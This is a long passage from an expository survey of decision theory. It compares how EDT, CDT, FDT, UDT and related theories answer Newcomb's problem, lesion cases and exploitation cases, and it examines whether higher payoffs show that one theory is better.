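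CDT's advice to Mary is just as sensitive, because shooting scores higher only while her credence that she has the lesion is below 0.25. Some theories also need a full list of options. For example, benchmark theory's advice to Mary changed when she gained the option of taking a pill, even though she was never going to take it.

Two cases can look alike but have different causal structures. Suppose a gene makes people smoke, and smokers tend to get cancer. If the gene causes the cancer directly, giving up smoking doesn't reduce the risk, and EDT gives bad advice. If the gene instead makes smoking cause cancer, smoking is dangerous for exactly the people who are likely to do it, and CDT seems to give bad advice. *Smoking lesion as a counterexample to CDT* presents this change as a way of turning paradoxes for EDT into paradoxes for CDT. The change often works, but it would fail here if the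 gene were common, because CDT would then also advise against smoking.

A case involving a predictor must specify what the predictor responds to. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, suppose the predictor puts the million in a box if and only if it expects the agent to take only that box. An agent who takes only that box when it is empty, and both boxes when it contains the million, makes every prediction false. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) avoids this problem by having the predictor predict only what she would do if she saw the million.

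After that change, FDT still recommends taking one box when it is full, but now recommends taking both when it is empty. If the predictor is 99% accurate, an agent who follows this policy averages $990,010, because she collects the $1,000 whenever the predictor has made a mistake. An agent who had to choose the same way whatever she saw would always take one box, leaving the $1,000 behind and averaging $990,000.

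This example also shows why it matters whether the agent chooses an act or a policy, which is a rule that assigns an act to each possible observation. If she evaluates only the act of taking one full box, she never has to consider what she would do with an empty one.

### One prisoner's dilemma, three diagrams

Verdicts on the prisoner's dilemma can differ even when the payoffs stay the same, because what the agent should do depends on what, if anything, links the two players.

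If nothing links the two players, her choice is no evidence about the other player's. With the payoffs used earlier, defecting then scores 1 more than cooperating under EDT, CDT and FDT.

The two players' choices might instead have a common cause. Altair's examples include studying decision theory at college and being briefed before the game. Altair represents such cases with a *causal Bayesian network*, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each variable has a probability for every combination of its direct causes. Here, arrows run from the common cause to both choices. EDT uses the probabilities as they stand, so it recommends cooperating if the players choose alike 90% of the time. CDT removes the arrow into the agent's own choice before calculating. The other player's choice then has the same probability whatever the agent does, so CDT recommends defecting.

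Finally, the players might run the same computation, like two calculators working out the same product. Altair uses such a pair to show why a common cause can't represent this link. Once an observer has inspected both machines and knows that they multiply correctly, she has nothing more to learn from how they were built. But if she hasn't worked out the product herself, seeing an odd digit on one machine should still make her nearly certain that the other shows an odd digit in the same place.

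The extra point that Yudkowsky added to his diagrams for the output of a computation, which Altair calls a *logical node*, supplies the missing link. FDT relies on the same link, which gives these verdicts at a 90% match:

| What links the players | EDT | CDT | FDT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | defect | defect | defect |
| A common cause, but no shared computation | cooperate | defect | defect |
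| A shared computation | cooperate | defect | cooperate |

If the other player is described only as "very similar to you", either of the last two rows could apply. EDT gives the same advice in both, but FDT doesn't. Altair regards the logical nodes as an addition to CDT, since TDT otherwise calculates as CDT does. Much of the disagreement between CDT and TDT is therefore about which diagram to draw.

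Altair's networks can represent EDT, CDT and TDT in one notation, but someone has to draw the network for each case. Altair concedes that deciding where to put logical nodes, and with what probabilities, is "not yet an algorithmic process". This hardly matters when the agents are exact copies. But if the other agent is a fellow student who has read the same books, an author can get either answer from TDT by adding or leaving out an arrow.

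### Choices made one after another

EDT's formula conditions on an act, but an agent with several choices ahead could condition on her next act or on everything she plans to do. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) shows that these two options give different theories. It models an agent who alternates between acting and observing, in an environment with a *hidden state* that may influence both what she does and what she sees.

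In Everitt and colleagues' version of the toxoplasmosis problem, an evidential agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it before she knows whether she will meet a kitten. If she conditions on her whole plan, she notices that she wouldn't pet a kitten, takes this as a sign that she is healthy, and doesn't see the doctor. If she conditions only on her next act, she sees the doctor. Either way, she won't pet a kitten if she meets one. CDT has only one natural extension to sequential decisions, because Everitt and colleagues prove that intervening on the whole plan and intervening on the next act give the same predictions. A CDT agent sees the doctor and pets the kitten.

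Timing can also change CDT's apparent answer to Newcomb's problem. Everitt and colleagues let the agent pay $300,000 for a contract that fines her $2,000 if she takes both boxes. If she can sign before the prediction, signing may cause the predictor to put the million in the opaque box, so CDT recommends signing and then taking one box. EDT also recommends taking one box, but without the contract. Comparing only the final choices would miss this disagreement.

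Everitt and colleagues also point out that CDT's verdict depends on where a modeller puts the uncertainty. A modeller can rewrite any of their models to have no hidden state, with all the uncertainty in how the environment happens to respond. Every observation keeps the same probability given what came before, and the evidential agents act as they did before. But CDT now agrees with the version of EDT that conditions on the next act, because there is no hidden state to hold fixed. Everitt and colleagues say that the modeller must ultimately decide what belongs in the hidden state, and that a general principle for deciding is an open question.

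A causal theorist would reply that the rewritten model misdescribes the lesion, which exists before the choice. That seems right, but then the probabilities alone don't determine CDT's verdict. The framework also leaves out logical links because they aren't causal. For example, an agent whose opponent runs the same source code faces someone who defects exactly when she does.

### Separating the act from the rule behind it

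The graphs used by MacDermott and colleagues add a second layer. Above each ordinary variable sits a *mechanism*, which determines how that variable responds to its causes. The mechanism above a decision is the agent's decision rule. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's mechanism depends on this rule, and the agent's act also depends on it. Write do(X) for setting X from outside, which removes the arrows into X. The theories then compute:

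EDT: expected utility given the act and her observations

CDT: expected utility given do(act) and her observations

FDT: expected utility given do(decision rule)

Unlike CDT, FDT chooses a rule and ignores the agent's observations. It also treats the arrows as logical dependence, so changing the rule changes it wherever the same code runs. To see what each difference contributes, MacDermott and colleagues consider *updateless CDT*, which also chooses a rule and ignores observations but allows only physical causes. It recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, whether or not the boxes are transparent, because the predictor responds to the rule. But it recommends defecting against a twin, because physically changing how one machine compiles the code doesn't affect the other machine.

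People often cite one-boxing as evidence for FDT's account of logical dependence. On this analysis, the twin case tests that account but the transparent boxes don't, because a theory without logical dependence gives the same answer as FDT there.

MacDermott and colleagues also ask how an agent could find out the probabilities that each theory uses. For EDT, she could watch similar agents and record what happens to them. For CDT, she could assign acts at random, provided that the predictor couldn't foresee the assignments. For FDT, nobody can yet say what experiment would reveal the consequences of a logical intervention. Their graphs cover problems with one decision, and their classification omits lexical ratificationism and benchmark theory. Applying those theories requires working out how act B would have turned out given that the agent chose act A, which means conditioning on A while intervening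 with B.

### Separating beliefs from facts

A theory can give poor advice because its rule is bad or because the agent has false beliefs, and diagrams often don't distinguish the two. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, uses *structural equations*, each of which specifies how one variable results from its causes and a random term. For Newcomb's problem, the main ones say:

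prediction := a function of the agent's traits, her decision theory and chance

act := a function of her decision theory, her beliefs, her traits and chance

The sign := means that causation runs from right to left. Her beliefs and her theory are separate variables, so one can change either without changing the other. An author who writes these equations must also specify whether the agent's theory affects the prediction. It may if the predictor reads her eye movements or neural activity, but not if the predictor knows only her age and education. Sjölander uses this distinction in a proposed measure of how well theories perform.

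The same equations show a gap in the smoking lesion problem. If someone follows EDT or CDT, her theory and beliefs determine whether she smokes. Sjölander points out that the lesion can affect smoking in another way only if some people in the population follow neither theory. If the correlation comes from those people, it may not apply to an EDT agent's own choice. A defender of EDT can then say that the problem gives the agent no reason to abstain, and a critic can reply by stipulating that the lesion works through her beliefs instead.

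Sjölander's framework so far covers only a single choice between two options by agents who act independently, so it can't represent a prisoner's dilemma or the two rooms. Its CDT agents maximise an average over the population, while a proposed "personal" theory maximises what each agent expects for herself. Most causal theorists would think they already hold the personal version, since CDT uses the agent's own credences about her own situation.

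None of these tools settles whether a choice is an intervention. As Schwarz explains in *Interventionist Decision Theory Without Interventions*, Meek and Glymour suggested that everyone should use EDT's formula, and that EDT and CDT disagree only about whether the acts are interventions. Stern adopts their framework in *Decision and Intervention* and argues that one can specify the details of Newcomb's problem so that the agent should think she cannot intervene. On this view, the two theories' verdicts on Newcomb's problem may reflect different beliefs about the act rather than different standards of rationality.

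Schwarz objects that "intervention" is a technical term here. The event that breaks the usual link between her character and her act could be a random electromagnetic fluctuation. She can't work out what to do by calculating what would follow from such a fluctuation, because she has no control over it.

### Six theories on six cases

The table compares the theories with the gaps filled in. It uses the payoffs and credences from earlier sections and assumes that the predictor is 99% accurate and the copy is exact. In the transparent case, the agent sees the million, and the predictor has predicted what she would do on seeing it. The last row is Dai's case of two copies in separate rooms who receive different inputs and earn money only if their outputs differ. An asterisk marks a verdict that depends on a disputed assumption.

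| | EDT | CDT | Lexical ratificationism | Benchmark theory | UDT 1.1 | FDT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newcomb's problem | one box* | two boxes | two boxes | two boxes | one box | one box |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a copy | cooperate | defect* | defect | defect | cooperate | cooperate |
| Smoking lesion | abstain* | smoke | smoke | smoke | smoke* | smoke* |
| Murder lesion | refrain | shoot* | refrain* | refrain* | shoot* | shoot* |
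| Transparent Newcomb | two boxes | two boxes | two boxes | two boxes | one box* | one box* |
| Two inputs | either* | either* | either* | either* | different outputs | different outputs* |

EDT's verdicts on Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion assume that the agent's choice still gives her evidence after she has examined her own beliefs and desires. Eells denied this. *Standard and non-standard newcomb problems* (1987) compares lesions to a predictor who makes her predictions come true by interfering with the agent's decision, and argues that causal and evidential theories, properly qualified, don't diverge in such cases. CDT's verdict on the game against the copy assumes that only physical causation counts.

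FDT recommends that Susan smoke because the lesion is a cause of her decision, and intervening on her decision rule removes any arrow from the lesion to the rule. The murder lesion has the same arrow to Mary's rule. If setting Mary's rule leaves her credence in the lesion at 0.2, shooting scores +2, as it does under CDT, and FDT recommends shooting. So FDT's reasoning about Susan, when applied to Mary, gives the verdict that Egan used against CDT.

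UDT 1.1 has a similar difficulty, because nobody has fully specified M, the part of its formula that predicts what follows from an output. The table assumes that M holds the lesion fixed. If M instead treats the output as evidence, UDT 1.1 recommends that Susan abstain and that Mary refrain. Either way, its recommendations match Egan's judgment in only one of the two cases. MacDermott and colleagues note that Dai intended UDT to be evidential, but they classify it with FDT because both theories seem to rely on the same kind of dependence.

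With the payoffs from Joyce (2012), CDT recommends shooting on Mary's initial credences. If she has to finish deliberating first, CDT permits either act. Armendt denies that the case is a counterexample to CDT on any of her credences. The verdicts of lexical ratificationism and benchmark theory depend on the assumption that shooting and refraining are her only options.

The one-boxing verdicts in the transparent case depend on the predictor tracking the agent's decision rule. If the predictor relied on school records instead, UDT 1.1 and FDT would give the agent no reason to leave the $1,000.

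In the two rooms, the first four theories permit either output if each copy thinks the other is equally likely to output A or B, or is sure that their outputs will match. If both copies were already confident that input 1 leads to A and input 2 leads to B, copies following any of the four theories would coordinate. FDT's entry depends on the formulation. MacDermott and colleagues treat FDT as choosing a whole rule, but they say that Yudkowsky and Soares's version chooses only the output for the current observation. That version may have the same fault that Dai found in UDT 1.0.

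### Why the number of correct cells is a poor score

Theories can be compared by counting their correct answers, but the totals depend on which answers are counted as correct. Suppose a one-boxer marks the table and counts as correct one-boxing in both versions of Newcomb's problem, cooperating with the copy, smoking, refraining and producing different outputs. If "either" counts as wrong, UDT 1.1 and FDT get five out of six, EDT three, lexical ratificationism and benchmark theory two each, and CDT one.

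A two-boxer who agrees about the lesions and the two rooms gets almost the reverse result. Lexical ratificationism and benchmark theory score five, CDT four, and EDT, UDT 1.1 and FDT two each. The score therefore depends mostly on the marker's opinion of Newcomb's problem, which is what the theories disagree about.

That opinion about Newcomb's problem also counts three times. Lewis argued that the prisoner's dilemma is a Newcomb problem, and the transparent boxes are a variation on it, so someone who is wrong about Newcomb's problem will probably be wrong in half the rows. The lesion cases overlap too, since moving an arrow in the causal diagram turns one into the other. The six rows therefore provide far fewer than six independent tests.

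A different choice of rows would change the winner. If the two-boxer adds the popcorn problem and Gupta's three smoking options, CDT gets both right, while lexical ratificationism and benchmark theory get both wrong. CDT then leads them by six to five. Nobody has drawn up a representative sample of decision problems. People usually publish a case because it counts against a rival theory, and many comparisons use cases chosen by a theory's own author. Altair says that TDT "consistently wins" on Newcomb-like problems, but compares the theories mainly on a medical case chosen to show EDT failing and a prisoner's dilemma chosen to show CDT failing. Wedgwood designed benchmark theory to handle Egan's cases and Dai designed UDT 1.1 to handle the two rooms, so we should expect each theory to get those cases right.

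Authors also tend to say which answers are correct without defending them. Sjölander complains that neither Joyce nor Levinstein and Soares give a formal reason for their verdicts on Newcomb's problem. He quotes Joyce's statement that he is "convinced" CDT is right about the problem, and Levinstein and Soares's claim that EDT gets it right and CDT gets it wrong. Altair defines a correct result as one that maximises expected utility, but adds that our intuitions partly determine which result that is.

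### Agreed answers and disputed ones

A better comparison would leave the disputed verdicts out of the score. DTBench, a set of 537 multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems, does this. A team at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, created it to test language models, and the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld wrote most of the questions. According to Epoch AI, which publishes DTBench results, 407 questions have objectively correct answers, and a second expert independently checked each one. The other 130 ask about attitudes, such as whether to take one box in Newcomb's problem. These don't count towards a model's accuracy, but the data include how often the model's answers match EDT's recommendations.

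The same division helps in comparing theories. One-boxers and two-boxers can both work out what CDT recommends in Newcomb's problem, given the states and credences, even though they disagree about whether the agent should take both boxes. Some of the asterisks in the table mark questions that are disputed only because they are incomplete. Once someone specifies whether FDT is used to choose a whole rule or a single output, its supporters and critics should be able to agree about what it recommends in the two rooms.

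Even when people agree about what a theory recommends, they still have to judge whether the recommendation is good. The most useful cases for this are ones where people who disagree about Newcomb's problem agree about what the agent should do. The two rooms case is one, because nobody thinks the copies should choose the same output and get nothing. Schwarz's coloured buttons case is another, because EDT and CDT both reject the green button, which benchmark theory's formula favours.

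## Does earning more show that a theory is better?

One-boxers and two-boxers agree that one-boxers usually get more money, even though they disagree about which verdicts are correct. Suppose that a thousand people play Newcomb's game, half of them take one box, and the predictor is right about 99% of each group. Then 495 of the 500 one-boxers receive $1,000,000, and 495 of the 500 two-boxers receive $1,000. One-boxers therefore ask causal theorists, "why ain'cha rich?" *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2009) states the principle behind this question, which is that if we expect people who use one theory to be generally richer than people who use another, we have at least some reason to favour the first theory.

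Joyce replies that the two groups were not offered the same things. In his version of the story, a psychologist offers you $1,000 on a Monday. He adds that on Friday he paid $1,000,000 into your bank account if he expected you to refuse. By Monday the million is in your account or it isn't, and refusing the thousand won't put it there. His point is easier to see if we sort the thousand players by what was in the opaque box:

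| | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Million in the box | 495 people get $1,000,000 | 5 people get $1,001,000 |
| Box empty | 5 people get $0 | 495 people get $1,000 |

In each row, the two-boxers get $1,000 more. One-boxers are richer overall only because nearly all of them are in the top row, and on Joyce's view their choice didn't put them there.

Gibbard and Harper made a similar reply: if someone is good at predicting behaviour and richly rewards predicted irrationality, irrational people will get rich. Meacham finds this unsatisfying, because it shows only that causal theorists can hold their position consistently. An evidentialist will answer that if an act predictably comes with a million dollars, it is the rational act. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, adds that the predictor rewards people it expects to take one box, whatever their reasons, and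 not irrationality as such. He thinks causal theorists should accept that rational agents sometimes end up worse off.

### Cases in which evidential agents end up poorer

A stronger reply is that evidential agents sometimes lose too. If both boxes are transparent, EDT and CDT both recommend taking both, and their followers usually get $1,000. The million goes to people who would leave behind $1,000 they can see. An evidentialist who thinks leaving it is irrational can't also hold that the richer group must be more rational.

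Frank Arntzenius constructed a case in which causal agents do better than evidential ones. The Yankees beat the Red Sox in 90% of their games, and before each game the agent must bet on one of the teams:

| | Yankees win | Red Sox win |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bet on Yankees | $1 | −$2 |
| Bet on Red Sox | −$1 | $2 |

Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells her whether she is going to win it. CDT still recommends the Yankees every time, because her bet has no effect on the game. EDT recommends the Red Sox whichever prediction she hears. If she is going to win, a bet on the Red Sox pays $2 instead of $1, and if she is going to lose, it costs her $1 instead of $2. Over ten games, the causal agent expects to gain $7 and the evidential agent expects to lose $7.

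Ahmed answers in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014) that long-run averages stop being relevant once the agent has more specific information. Among people who have heard that they will win, those who bet on the Red Sox do better, but what an agent hears depends on how she bets. Someone who always backs the Yankees hears nine times out of ten that she will win, while someone who always backs the Red Sox hears this one time in ten. Ahmed compares the agent's bets while holding fixed what she has heard, much as Joyce compares choices while holding fixed what is in the box. But the agent knows what the predictor has told her and doesn't know what is in the box, and this difference matters to an evidentialist but not to a causal theorist.

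Both theories also lose in a case devised by Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, the first worth 1/2 to Eve, the second 1/4, and so on, and offers her all of them within two minutes. If she accepts infinitely many, she loses her place in Eden, which is worth 10 to her. One more piece never makes the difference between a finite and an infinite number, so each piece is worth taking. She takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. Arntzenius and his co-authors blame her inability to bind herself in advance, since under either theory she would commit to stopping after some finite number if she could.

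Meacham considers excusing every bad result that arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. An evidential agent who could bind herself would commit to taking one box before she saw into the transparent boxes, and to backing the Yankees before she heard any predictions, so neither case would count against EDT. Newcomb's problem would still count against CDT, because the predictor may have made its prediction before the agent was born, in which case she has no causal reason to commit to one-boxing. The excuse would therefore revive the one-boxers' argument. Meacham rejects the excuse. An agent who can bind herself has extra options and so faces a different problem. Her success there doesn't excuse a theory's advice to someone without those options.

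### Testing theories instead of acts

Greene wants to make success the main test of a decision theory. He compares decision theorists to pharmacologists, who give a treatment, control for everything else and see what happens. He thinks the two sides in the debate over Newcomb's problem are running different experiments. If we vary the *act* and hold fixed everything it doesn't cause, including the prediction, taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more. If we vary the *theory* the agent uses, starting from when she could first adopt it, the prediction changes too, and theories that recommend one-boxing yield about $1 million, whether or not the boxes are transparent.

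His main reason for testing theories is that rationality shouldn't be a handicap. Weakness, false beliefs and bad luck can all keep someone from getting what she wants, but it would be odd if being rational did too. He also takes an example from the economist Thomas Schelling. Two people in separate rooms each name heads or tails, and both win a prize if they match. Standard game theory gives them no reason to prefer either answer, and if they pick at random they win half the time. Most people say "heads" and do much better than that. Schelling thought a rule with such results is rational even if nobody can derive it from axioms.

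A decision problem describes what the agent believes, but beliefs alone don't determine how much anyone earns. Greene solves this by imagining a world in which the agent's beliefs are accurate. If she is 99% confident in the predictor, the predictor in that world is right 99% of the time. He points out that philosophers already do this when they say that one-boxers get rich, because Nozick's original story specifies only how confident the agent is in the predictor.

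In Susan's case, neither her act nor her theory affects whether she has the lesion. In the experiment, then, the same share of people have the lesion whatever theory they use, and a theory that recommends abstaining only deprives them of the pleasure of smoking. So Greene's test favours theories that recommend one-boxing and smoking. Yudkowsky and Soares reach the same verdicts in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), where they describe the best agent as the one who does best "in terms of utility achieved".

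A causal theorist can accept every result of these experiments. Adopting a theory is an act, and CDT implies that becoming a one-boxer before the predictor looks would be worthwhile. But if someone offered a million dollars for taking a drug that causes foolish decisions, taking it might be sensible, even though the later decisions would still be foolish. Greene sees that the dispute is about which variable to test. His argument that rationality shouldn't be a handicap will persuade people who already think that two-boxers do badly through some fault of their own, which Joyce denies.

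The test also supports one-boxing in fewer cases than it first seems to. If the predictor made its prediction before the agent was born, her theory can't have influenced it. Greene says an experiment on such a case would test whatever produced the agent, not her decision-making. He therefore sets aside the version of Newcomb's problem that Meacham uses against agents who follow causal decision theory and can bind themselves.

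Writing down a theory that passes the test has also proved hard. David Gauthier proposed following whatever plan it would have been best to adopt at some earlier time, but he didn't specify the time. Edward McClennen's agents stick to plans they have actually resolved on, which doesn't help someone who first hears of the prediction when she sees the boxes. Meacham's agents do what they would have bound themselves to do given their initial credences, before they had any evidence. Greene argues that this rule must use causal expected utility to get the smoking lesion right. Its advice about Newcomb's problem then depends on the agent's initial credence that the prediction was still to come. With a near-perfect predictor, the rule recommends two-boxing if that credence is below about 0.001. Greene suggests that FDT might avoid this difficulty, but he suspects that no theory does best in every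 suitable problem.

### Imposing a theory on a whole population

"Utility achieved" can mean the average utility of the people who now make a choice, or the average if everyone made it. On the numbers used earlier, people who choose to smoke average −30 and people who choose to abstain average −5, because most of the smokers have the lesion. Abstaining therefore does better on the first measure. But if 20% of a population has the lesion, the average is 0 if everyone smokes and −10 if everyone abstains, so smoking does better on the second.

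Sjölander proposes a measure for a policy-maker choosing one decision theory to teach everyone. A theory's score is the average utility people would have if everyone followed it.

For Newcomb's problem, the score is:

1,000 × (chance of taking both boxes) + 1,000,000 × (chance that the million is there)

Both chances are the ones that would hold if everyone followed the theory. Teaching a two-boxing theory instead of a one-boxing theory gains $1,000 for certain. If teaching the one-boxing theory raises the chance of the million by Δ, that theory scores higher only if 1,000,000 × Δ > 1,000, or Δ > 0.001.

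An accurate predictor doesn't necessarily meet this condition. Suppose the predictor knows only people's age and education, which are closely related to the decision theories they now hold. It could be 99% accurate today, but teaching everyone EDT wouldn't change its predictions, so Δ would be 0. If half the population gets the million either way, people would average $500,000 if they all one-boxed and $501,000 if they all two-boxed. If the predictor instead reads people's brain activity, teaching them EDT might raise their chance of getting the million from 1% to 99%. They would then average $990,000 by one-boxing, compared with $11,000 by two-boxing.

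The best policy could even be to randomise. Suppose the chance of a two-boxing prediction is the square of the agent's chance of two-boxing. The highest-scoring theory is then one on which she takes both boxes with a probability of 1 in 2,000, though this earns her an average of only 25 cents more per game than always taking one box.

Sjölander's measure is explicit, and it reveals a detail that most versions of the story omit. But it isn't neutral between the theories, because it depends on what *would happen* if someone changed people's decision theories, which is a causal question. An evidentialist could prefer to compare the people who already follow each theory, so the disagreement about acts becomes a disagreement about how to score theories. With the predictor that uses age and education, people who now follow EDT are much richer than those who follow CDT, but teaching EDT to the rest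 would make nobody richer.

Sjölander also proves that his personal decision theory, on which each agent chooses what she expects to be best for herself, gets the highest possible score under two assumptions. Suppose that smoking gives a utility of 1 to 70% of people and 0 to the other 30%, and that abstaining does the reverse. He defines CDT by population averages, so it recommends that everyone smoke, which gives an average utility of 0.7. If everyone follows personal decision theory and knows which group she is in, the average is 1.

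One assumption is that a theory affects people's utility only through the acts it leads them to choose. The other is that the beliefs people use in applying their theory are correct. This means that followers of EDT or CDT know the relevant population averages, while personal decision theorists know exactly what each act would bring them personally. Unsurprisingly, people who know the outcome of every option and choose the best one do at least as well as anyone else. The proof doesn't show that personal decision theory is best for people who are unsure about their own case, and most of decision theory is about such people.

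In Newcomb's problem, the assumption about acts fails whenever the agent's theory influences the prediction. Personal decision theory recommends two-boxing there, so it scores the same as CDT, and it scores lower than EDT when Δ is above 0.001.

### Selling boxes to a causal theorist

Another test involving money is whether someone could reliably take it from people who follow a theory. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (2021), Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer describe a seller who offers two boxes at $1 each. The buyer may buy one box or neither. The seller has put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer would not buy, and her predictions are 75% accurate.

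The buyer can't think that each box has more than a 50% chance of being the one the seller expected her to buy. So she must think that at least one box has at least a 50% chance of containing $3. That box is worth at least $1.50 to her and costs $1, so CDT recommends buying. But whichever box she buys, there is a 75% chance that the seller predicted her choice and left it empty. The box she buys is therefore worth 75 cents on average, and she loses an average of 25 cents. EDT values the box at 75 cents, so it recommends buying nothing.

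More deliberation doesn't help, because the argument works for any credences she might settle on. As in the similar case earlier with two boxes and an envelope, a sufficiently risk-averse buyer would decline.

A causal theorist can try Joyce's reply again: people who buy nothing usually had better options, because the seller foresaw that they wouldn't buy and put $3 in both boxes. The reply is less comforting here because two-boxers in Newcomb's problem never leave with less than they brought, whereas these buyers lose money on average and could have kept it by doing nothing.

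CDT's advice to the buyer also changes over time. Suppose she knows on Monday that the offer will come on Tuesday. She can foresee that she will buy a box and lose an average of 25 cents. CDT therefore recommends paying up to that much on Monday to cancel the offer, even though she could decline it for free on Tuesday.

### Blackmailing an evidential theorist

EDT agents can be exploited too. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe an artificial EDT agent that trades shares and thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who has read the agent's source code and can predict it perfectly, finds out whether there is a scandal. If either there is a scandal or the agent will pay on receiving his message, but not both, he sends the message, which asks for $100 million and explains all this.

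This case has the same structure as the letter about termites, so EDT recommends paying, because it scores paying at −$100 million and refusing at −$150 million. CDT recommends refusing. An agent that would refuse loses 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million on average. An agent that would pay also loses this $0.6 million, and it pays $100 million in the 99.6% of cases without a scandal, so its average loss is $100.2 million.

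Soares and Fallenstein give a matching case against CDT. The researcher can release a virus that will cost both him and the agent $150 million unless the agent pays him $100 million within a day. He releases it only if he is confident that the agent will pay. CDT recommends paying once the virus is out, so he releases it when the agent follows CDT, but not when the agent would refuse to pay.

As with one-boxing, CDT recommends that the agent rewrite itself to refuse only if the researcher hasn't yet copied its code. If he already has the code, the agent may be sure that he will release the virus whatever it does now. Modifying itself to refuse would then raise its loss from $100 million to $150 million, so the agent might pay up to $49 million to avoid the modification.

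Being open to exploitation is a defect in an agent that will meet people who know how it works, but it is a poor measure of a theory by itself. Someone who refuses every trade and every demand can't be exploited in any of these ways, but she also misses every bargain. Agents who follow either of the two standard theories can be exploited by at least one kind of person, so counting exploiters doesn't favour either theory. To say which theory is worse, we would need to know how often agents meet sellers who can predict them and how often they meet blackmailers with inside information.

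### Two choices in a row

Ahmed uses a sequence of choices to attack the simplest argument for two-boxing, which is that you shouldn't choose an option if you know that a particular alternative would have left you better off. He argues that whatever supports this principle also supports a second one, that you shouldn't make a series of choices if you know that a particular alternative series would have left you better off. He then describes a case in which CDT violates the second principle.

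The agent first faces a version of Newcomb's problem in which the transparent box is empty and the opaque box contains $100 if the predictor expected one-boxing. Before she sees what she has won, she must bet on whether the prediction was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. Her total winnings are:

| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
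| --- | --- | --- |
| One box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

She is almost certain that the predictor is right, so she will bet "right". Since she knows she will bet this way, CDT recommends one-boxing if she is confident that the predictor expected her to one-box, and two-boxing if she is confident that it expected her to two-box. So she ends up in the first row or the third. But the fourth row dominates the first, and the second dominates the third. Ahmed concludes that the principle about single choices is "completely unmotivated".

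Schwarz answers in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* that an agent controls only her current choice and should treat her later choices like another person's acts. Two players who both defect in a prisoner's dilemma would have done better by both cooperating, but neither could bring that about alone. Similarly, an agent who takes one box and then bets "right" may know that the fourth row would have been better, but to reach it she would have had to choose differently both times, and she never controls both choices at once.

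Schwarz admits it is still puzzling that CDT's advice depends on whether the agent makes the two choices together or one after the other, since she learns nothing relevant between them and wants the same things throughout. If she made them together, and the predictor couldn't foresee how she would resolve indecision, the only stable state would be indecision between the second and fourth rows, which is worth $75. If she makes them separately, the first choice has three stable states: deciding on one box, deciding on both, and staying undecided. He favours a version of CDT that picks the best of these, deciding on one box, which gives her an expected payoff of about $125.

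So the agent who follows a dominated plan earns more than the agent who avoids one. EDT also recommends one-boxing and betting "right". Ahmed's case shows a tension between CDT's advice and the reasoning people give for it, which would be a problem for CDT even if its followers earned the most. Schwarz's reply removes most of the tension, if one accepts that carrying out a plan can be rational even when choosing it would be irrational.

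### Which problems are fair?

Any test that compares theories by their payoffs must limit which problems count. If a demon killed everyone who follows CDT, their deaths would not be evidence about the quality of CDT's advice. Greene compares this to a drug trial in which someone poisons all the patients who receive the drug and none of the others. He therefore requires that the rewards and punishments in a problem make no essential reference to the agent's decision theory. Newcomb's problem meets this requirement, because the predictor considers only how many boxes people will take.

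The restriction rests on the idea that agents can adapt to a rule about acts. Lewis observed that if someone announces a large fine for the option EDT recommends, EDT stops recommending it. An agent can adapt to a penalty for following EDT only by giving up EDT. But even under this restriction, no theory can always win, because Skalse's recipe for defeating any given theory also pays people only for the box they take.

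People also disagree about what else has to be equal. Joyce's reply amounts to saying that in a fair comparison, both players' boxes have the same contents. We then have to compare people within one row of the table of a thousand players, and two-boxers win. If fairness only requires the same rules for everyone, we may compare the column totals, and one-boxers win. Neither standard is unreasonable, but each favors the side that would propose it.

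Comparing EDT with UDT requires a similar choice about which problems are fair. In counterfactual mugging, what people win after heads depends on whether they *would* have paid after tails, and UDT's followers do better than EDT's. This counts in UDT's favor if a fair problem may reward people for what they would do in a situation that never arises. If payoffs may depend only on what people actually do, and on predictions of that, the case doesn't count and UDT loses one of its main advantages. Greene's requirement allows counterfactual mugging because it excludes only rewards and punishments for using a particular theory, but an evidentialist could reasonably ask why it shouldn't also exclude rewards for what people would have done.

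### Using payoffs to judge a revision

Still, payoffs are sometimes good evidence that a revision has made a theory better or worse. For three of the earlier cases, the table gives the average payoff for people who now make each choice and the average for a whole population taught to make it. These averages hold if the teaching doesn't change who has which lesion and the three lesions in Gupta's case are equally common.

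| | People who now choose this | Everyone, if taught to choose this |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Susan smokes / abstains | −30 / −5 | 0 / −10 |
| Mary shoots / refrains | −22 / 0 | +2 / 0 |
| Gupta's man smokes cigars / gives up both | 5 / 1 | 5 / 0.33 |

The first column of results repeats EDT's scores and the second repeats CDT's. When a theory can't influence the states, measuring its success in either of these ways applies EDT or CDT again, so the result can't independently support either one. Benchmark theory and lexical ratificationism both changed CDT's advice to Mary from shooting to refraining. That change gains 22 by the first measure and loses 2 by the second, and a causal theorist has no reason to accept the first.

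In Gupta's case both measures count against lexical ratificationism, so Egan's complaint doesn't depend on which one we use. The evidence for Dai's repair of UDT is even better. With the same rooms, inputs and rules of the game, the two copies in separate rooms earned nothing under UDT 1.0 and $20 under UDT 1.1, and nobody has a theory on which they were right to earn nothing. Even there, the payoff shows only that the new rule handles this case, because a rule with a special clause about two rooms would earn the same $20.

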